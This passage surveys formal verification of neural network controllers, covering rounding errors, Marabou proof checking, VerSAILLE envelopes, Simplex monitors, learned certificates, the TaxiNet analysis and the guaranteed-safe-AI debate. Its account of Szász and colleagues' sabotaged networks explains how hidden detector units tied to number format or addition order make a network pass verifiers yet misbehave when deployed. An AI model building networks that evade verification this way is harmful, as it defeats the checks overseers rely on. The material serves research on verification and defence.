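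Rounding can cause errors in both the verifier and the deployed network. The verifier usually rounds, so it may "prove" something false about the exact network. Reluplex, for example, used 64-bit numbers and repaired its equations whenever the accumulated error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Even if the verifier's result is correct for the exact network, the deployed network may behave differently from the exact one.

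VNN-COMP had to change its rules because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received points for a "counterexample" to it. Since 2026, the rules have required a counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output meets the constraints only within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers no longer treat the result as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard program also rounds, so the answer in borderline cases depends on the software.

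In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs on which rounding makes a supposedly verified network fail, and found them for two verifiers.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine that runs them. They added *detector* units to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. The result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels. One version labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Another version did the reverse.

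Other detectors respond to the order of additions. The hardest one to catch adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In this order, the 32-bit result is 512. If the machine starts with 2²⁴, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. Software libraries choose the order to suit the processor and the number of images they handle at once. On a graphics processor, one of the order-sensitive networks was 0.11 per cent accurate when it received the images one at a time, and 98.11 per cent accurate when it received them in groups of ten.

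Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on these networks. A verifier passed if it never certified a network as robust on any of 100 test images.

| What the detector responds to | Configurations that failed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit numbers | 10 |
| order of additions, easy version | 0 |
| order of additions, medium version | 6 |
| order of additions, hard version | 10 |

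The hard version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested, so its failure is only theoretical so far. The number-format failures matter in practice because both formats are in common use. Like the crafted proofs that Lean's kernel wrongly accepted, these networks were sabotaged deliberately, so they matter mainly when a network comes from someone else and the verifier is supposed to establish that it is harmless.

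If the machine always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order and round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues proved that bounds computed this way also hold for the deployed network. A small controller on a single processor can keep to a fixed, known order more easily than an image classifier on a graphics processor. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the worst one, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, for which one can bound the rounding error in advance.

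Modeling a network with exact real numbers is a simplification that makes verification more manageable than treating the deployed network exactly, as a function on bits. Isac and colleagues recall that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks with low-precision whole-number weights and claims about individual bits. This means it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and probably harder.

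The developers of PyRAT, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, claim that it takes rounding into account. They made this claim without restriction in their 2025 description, but in the 2026 one they limited it to ordinary processors, excluding graphics processors. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier that outputs a proof doesn't have to be free of rounding errors or bugs, as long as a simpler program checks the proof with exact arithmetic. The difficult case is a proof that no counterexample exists. In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

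Marabou's proofs are trees. Each branching point splits on a ReLU, and each end point contains a list of numbers which show that the linear constraints there contradict each other. Suppose we want to prove that N(e) never exceeds 2, and split on the second unit again:

- If the second unit is off, then e ≤ 1 and y = 2f. Since e is at most 1, f is at most 1 too. Doubling f ≤ 1 gives 2f ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2. The proof records the multiplier 2.
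- If the second unit is on, then e ≥ 1, so f = e and g = e − 1. Substituting these into y = 2f − 2g gives y = 2, which again contradicts y > 2.

*Farkas's lemma*, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. The checker only has to multiply the constraints by the multipliers it is given, add them up and confirm that the result is impossible, so it doesn't need the lemma. An outside solver could supply the multipliers for the car proof in the same way. Even a very weak theory can justify each step, because the arithmetic involves only fractions.

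Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that also rounded numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that computes with exact numbers. They proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts the numbers at an end point, the linear constraints there have no solution. They also proved that each split on a ReLU covers all cases, and that the eight rules by which Marabou derives one limit from another are correct. But they left it to future work to combine these results into a single theorem that the checker never accepts a false proof.

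Desmartin and colleagues tested the new checker on 90 claims about a network that steers a small robot. It took about 106 seconds per proof on average, roughly 2,000 times as long as Marabou's C++ checker, which took about 0.05 seconds. Exact arithmetic explains part of the slowdown, but they attribute much of it to data structures chosen for being easy to reason about. They expect faster data structures to help. Larger networks would need this improvement because a proof tree grows with every split. Reluplex needed 1.5 million splits for its first claim about ACAS Xu.

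Exact checking removes the verifier's own rounding errors, but the theorem is still about a network that computes with real numbers. An exact checker would correctly accept the proof that N(e) never exceeds 2, even though a 32-bit processor outputs 4 when e is 16,777,218.

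## Neural networks inside a verified control loop

A proof that the tank is safe has to cover how the plant responds to the pump network's output N(e). Proving that N(e) always lies between 0 and 2 is not enough, because a network that always outputs 2 meets that bound and floods the tank.

Suppose the target level is 90, so that e = 90 − h. In each cycle the level rises by N(90 − h) and falls by whatever people draw from the tank. It is then enough to prove this about the network:

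if 0 ≤ h ≤ 100, then h + N(90 − h) ≤ 100.

This is true because N outputs 0 when h is at least 90 and outputs at most 2 otherwise. The claim is about a single cycle, but it makes h ≤ 100 an invariant of the loop, so the tank never overflows.

For larger systems, engineers can prove that the network always stays within limits already known to be safe, let a small verified program override it, or train a second network to supply the invariant.

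### Proving that a network stays inside a safe envelope

A *control envelope* is a rule that permits several actions in each state, all of them safe. The braking car's controller is an example, since it may always brake and may accelerate whenever condition G holds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, which turns a proof about an envelope into a property of a network.

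Their main example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars and v the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative while the rear car catches up. At least every T seconds, the network reads p and v and chooses a, the rate at which v changes. Braking makes a positive, up to a maximum of B. The method has four steps:

1. Prove in differential dynamic logic (dL) that the cars never collide if the controller obeys the envelope. The invariant is p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp.
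2. Derive from the envelope a formula that states which values of a it permits for given p and v. The main part is p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B), which means that an emergency stop will still be possible after T seconds. Another part rules out a collision before then.
3. Have a network verifier search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's output violates this formula.
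4. If no such state exists, conclude that the network never causes a collision.

Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and T = 0.1. Suppose the gap is 5 and v is −25. An emergency stop uses 625/200 = 3.125 of the gap, so the invariant holds. If the network outputs a = 0, the gap shrinks to 2.5 by the next decision, and a collision is then unavoidable. The verifier in step 3 searches for mistakes like this.

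To justify step 4, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program that picks arbitrary output values and discards the run unless they match the network's outputs. If step 3 finds no counterexample, the envelope permits everything this program does from a state in the invariant. The proof about the envelope therefore covers the network too, for trips of any length.

For a ReLU network, step 3 is a question in Tarski's decidable theory of the reals. But the formula contains squares and products, and the usual network verifiers accept only linear constraints. The tool N³V encloses the curves between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. Any counterexample lies in a region where every ReLU stays on or stays off, so the network is linear there. An exact solver can then test the original formula with only the network's inputs as variables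 (two for the car).

N³V found unsafe outputs for about 3 per cent of the inputs of a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units. The researchers retrained the network twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the unsafe regions. N³V then proved the new network safe in 124 seconds, except for gaps below 0.08 at low relative speeds, which an emergency brake could cover. The researchers also tried four tools that compute which states a network and its plant can reach within a limited time. On 0.009 per cent of the same states, only one tool proved anything, taking 711 seconds to establish safety for a tenth of a second.

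The second case study was an airship that had to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. After 1.4 million training steps, its network completed a 30,000-step test without a crash. N³V still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The training wind was uniformly random, and the gust sequences that exposed the fault almost never occurred during training.

The third was a set of collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs each, one for each previous advisory. The researchers used the envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe for ACAS X, but considered only cases where the other aircraft flies level and left out the advisory "clear of conflict". In these cases, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. For each of the other six, N³V listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the pilot has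 been told to climb, the network changes this to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. A less thorough search with the other aircraft climbing or descending also found counterexamples for the two networks that were safe when it flew level.

### Letting a verified monitor overrule the network

In the *Simplex architecture*, an untrusted controller normally runs the plant, a simple safe controller serves as backup, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's inventors wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. For the tank, the monitor could pass the network's output a to the pump only if h + a ≤ 100, and otherwise switch the pump off. The safety proof then needs no facts about the network, even if it has billions of weights.

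The difficulty is in the switching rule, because the backup has to take over while it can still prevent harm. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* has engineers design this rule anew for each system. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive it from the safety proof instead. Their method, which also produced the checks in the robot's sandbox, starts from the dL formula

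⟨ctrl⟩ x = x⁺,

where x⁺ stands for the values after the controller has acted. The formula means that the verified controller could have produced these values. dL's rules then reduce it to a formula of plain arithmetic, which a processor can evaluate in every cycle.

VerSAILLE obtains the formula in its second step in the same way. It proves in advance that the network satisfies the formula for all inputs, whereas a monitor evaluates the formula only for the inputs that occur. The monitor needs far less computation and works for any network, but the engineer doesn't know beforehand how often the backup will take over. An airship with a network like the one above would remain safe under a monitor, but the backup might control it for much of a storm.

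A monitor can also decide during operation whether to rely on the learned controller, by computing where the plant could go next. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this for controllers that include foundation models, which are large networks trained for many purposes. A verified safe controller takes over when the forecast no longer justifies relying on the learned one. The monitor has to compute the forecast in the time available in each control cycle.

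Both kinds of monitor need the state of the plant as input. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to plants that the controller can only partly observe. But if the gap p comes from a second network that reads camera images, a wrong p can make the monitor approve a dangerous action.

### Learning the invariant

So far a person has had to find the invariant. For a complicated plant, engineers can instead train a network to compute a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

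- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 before a cycle, it is at most 0 afterwards.

"B ≤ 0" is then a safety invariant. For the tank with network N and a starting level of 50, B could be h − 95. A *Lyapunov function* instead shows that a system settles down. It is 0 at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls along every run, much as a ranking function falls with every pass of a loop. For the coasting car with v′ = −v, v² works because it changes at the rate −2v².

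Training makes violations of these conditions rare in the sampled states but doesn't rule them out in between. A solver searches for a violation, and if it finds one, the engineers can add that state to the training data and try again. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes two approaches. One translates the plant, the network and the conditions into a formula for an SMT solver or an optimiser. The other uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change. For example, if a quantity changes by at most 3 per unit of distance along a line, and is below −0.03 at points 0.01 apart, it must be negative everywhere between them.

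Nobody has to trust the training process, because the solver checks its result. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), considers learned certificates promising for systems such as power grids, since checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. But if the certificate is itself a network, checking it is as hard as proving anything else about a network of that size. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that related work on guarantees for unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 units in similar settings. The certificate networks in the 2026 verification competition were small too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* verifies the certificate while the system operates rather than beforehand.

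| Design | What engineers prove | What they still have to trust | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| network inside an envelope | The envelope permits every output of the network, so the loop is safe forever. | the plant model, the dL prover, the network verifier, the sensors, the rounding in the deployed network | dL for the envelope, Tarski's theory for a ReLU network |
| monitor and backup | The loop is safe whatever the network outputs. | the plant model, the dL prover, the sensors, any unverified code in the monitor or backup | dL for the model, HOL if they also verify the code as for the robot |
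| learned certificate | The certificate meets its conditions in every state. | the plant model, the solver, the sensors, the rounding in the deployed network | Tarski's theory for ReLU networks and polynomial plants, with induction over cycles or dL for continuous motion |

None of this requires axioms anywhere near the strength of ZFC.

### When nobody can write the specification

Stronger axioms don't help with the sensors either if a neural network supplies the readings. If the network has to recognise pedestrians, no formula defines when its answer is correct. People train networks for this task because they can't write down the rule.

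This differs from incompleteness because there is no precise claim to prove about the pedestrian, whereas the safety of the sabotaged tank is a precise claim that a theory stronger than ZFC can prove. Local robustness is precise, but a network that gives the same wrong label to a picture and all its neighbours also satisfies it.

One substitute is a model of the camera. In 2022 Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate runway images from an aircraft's position, and analysed the two networks together. Their result covers only the images the generator can produce, and there is no proof that these include everything a real camera would see.

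Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is heading. The researchers divided the distances into five classes and the headings into three, then counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 labelled images. These are the results for the heading:

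| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They combined this table and a similar one for distance with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft to form a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The program PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees from it.

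For instance, suppose the aircraft is on the line but heading right. TaxiNet classifies the position correctly with probability 0.842 and misclassifies the heading as left with probability 0.107. Both happen about 9 per cent of the time. When they do, the controller steers further right, and in the model the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle.

The researchers also added a check for values inside TaxiNet that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after too many failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and on those TaxiNet classified the heading correctly 76 per cent of the time, up from 70. The calculated risk of an accident fell.

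PRISM's answer is correct for the table, but the table describes the real system only under assumptions that no one can prove. The test images must be independent samples of what the camera will see, and conditions must not change later. If no test image shows snow, the calculated risk does not cover taxiing in snow. The error rates are also estimates. The researchers computed confidence intervals for the risk, but could do so within their two-hour limit only for runs of four steps.

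The calculation also treats errors in successive images as independent. Suppose it is dark 10 per cent of the time, and the network errs on half of the dark images and none of the bright ones. Its overall error rate is 5 per cent, so if errors were independent, the probability of two in a row would be 0.25 per cent. But darkness lasts from one image to the next, so the true probability is a quarter of 10 per cent, or 2.5 per cent. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces this problem for TaxiNet by using separate tables for bright and dark conditions.

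### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems far more general than a taxiing aircraft. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They require three components:

- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
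- A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For the braking car, these are the equations of motion, the condition x ≤ m and a dL prover. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a proof of perfect safety. The world model can leave things out, but it should if possible be an *overapproximation*, which allows every effect that could really occur and perhaps some that couldn't. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are.

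In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objected mainly to the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He argued that even if they did, nobody could obtain models and initial measurements accurate enough to derive strong guarantees for AI systems in the real world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that one kind of proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

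Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had overstated the aim, because a specification can permit a small probability of harm. This answers the charge that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. But a probability bound depends on the world model just as a proof does, and the TaxiNet study shows how much one has to assume even for an aircraft on a taxiway.

Another advocate argued that by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property a system has must have a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for sentences that are true in all models of the axioms. If ZFC is consistent, the sabotaged tank is safe, but the statement that it is safe is false in some nonstandard models of ZFC. The advocate's conclusion is right for a system with finitely many states, but those states must include the states of its surroundings, so the argument doesn't answer Dickson.

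Overapproximation is the more serious reply. The tank model doesn't need to predict how much water people will draw, because the proof works for any amount. It is unclear whether this works outside engineering. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an advocate's answer to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. It is safe to assume that people might do anything after reading an AI system's advice, but one can prove almost nothing useful from that assumption. A narrower model might exclude the manipulation that the specification is meant to prevent. Nobody has shown how to find a model that avoids both problems.

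The guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, and ModelPlex monitors check at run time whether it does. Another comment on the same post was therefore mistaken in claiming that run-time monitoring would be pointless if one believed in the guarantee.

Both camps see value in verified software, where the world model can be a description of a processor. The largest public project based on Dalrymple's ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has since moved towards verified software. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched the programme under him in 2024. It had set aside £18 million for machine-learning research, and the chosen team was to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025).

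ARIA stopped the selection around that deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon gain the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme. She reported that the £18 million had gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that the first applications would be in cybersecurity. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now thought timely international agreement on this less likely. Neither she nor Dalrymple gave the difficulty of modelling the world as a reason for the changes, so the changes don't settle the dispute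 in Dickson's favour. Physical systems remain among the later goals. One design Ammann describes for them has a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a single certificate for the three together.
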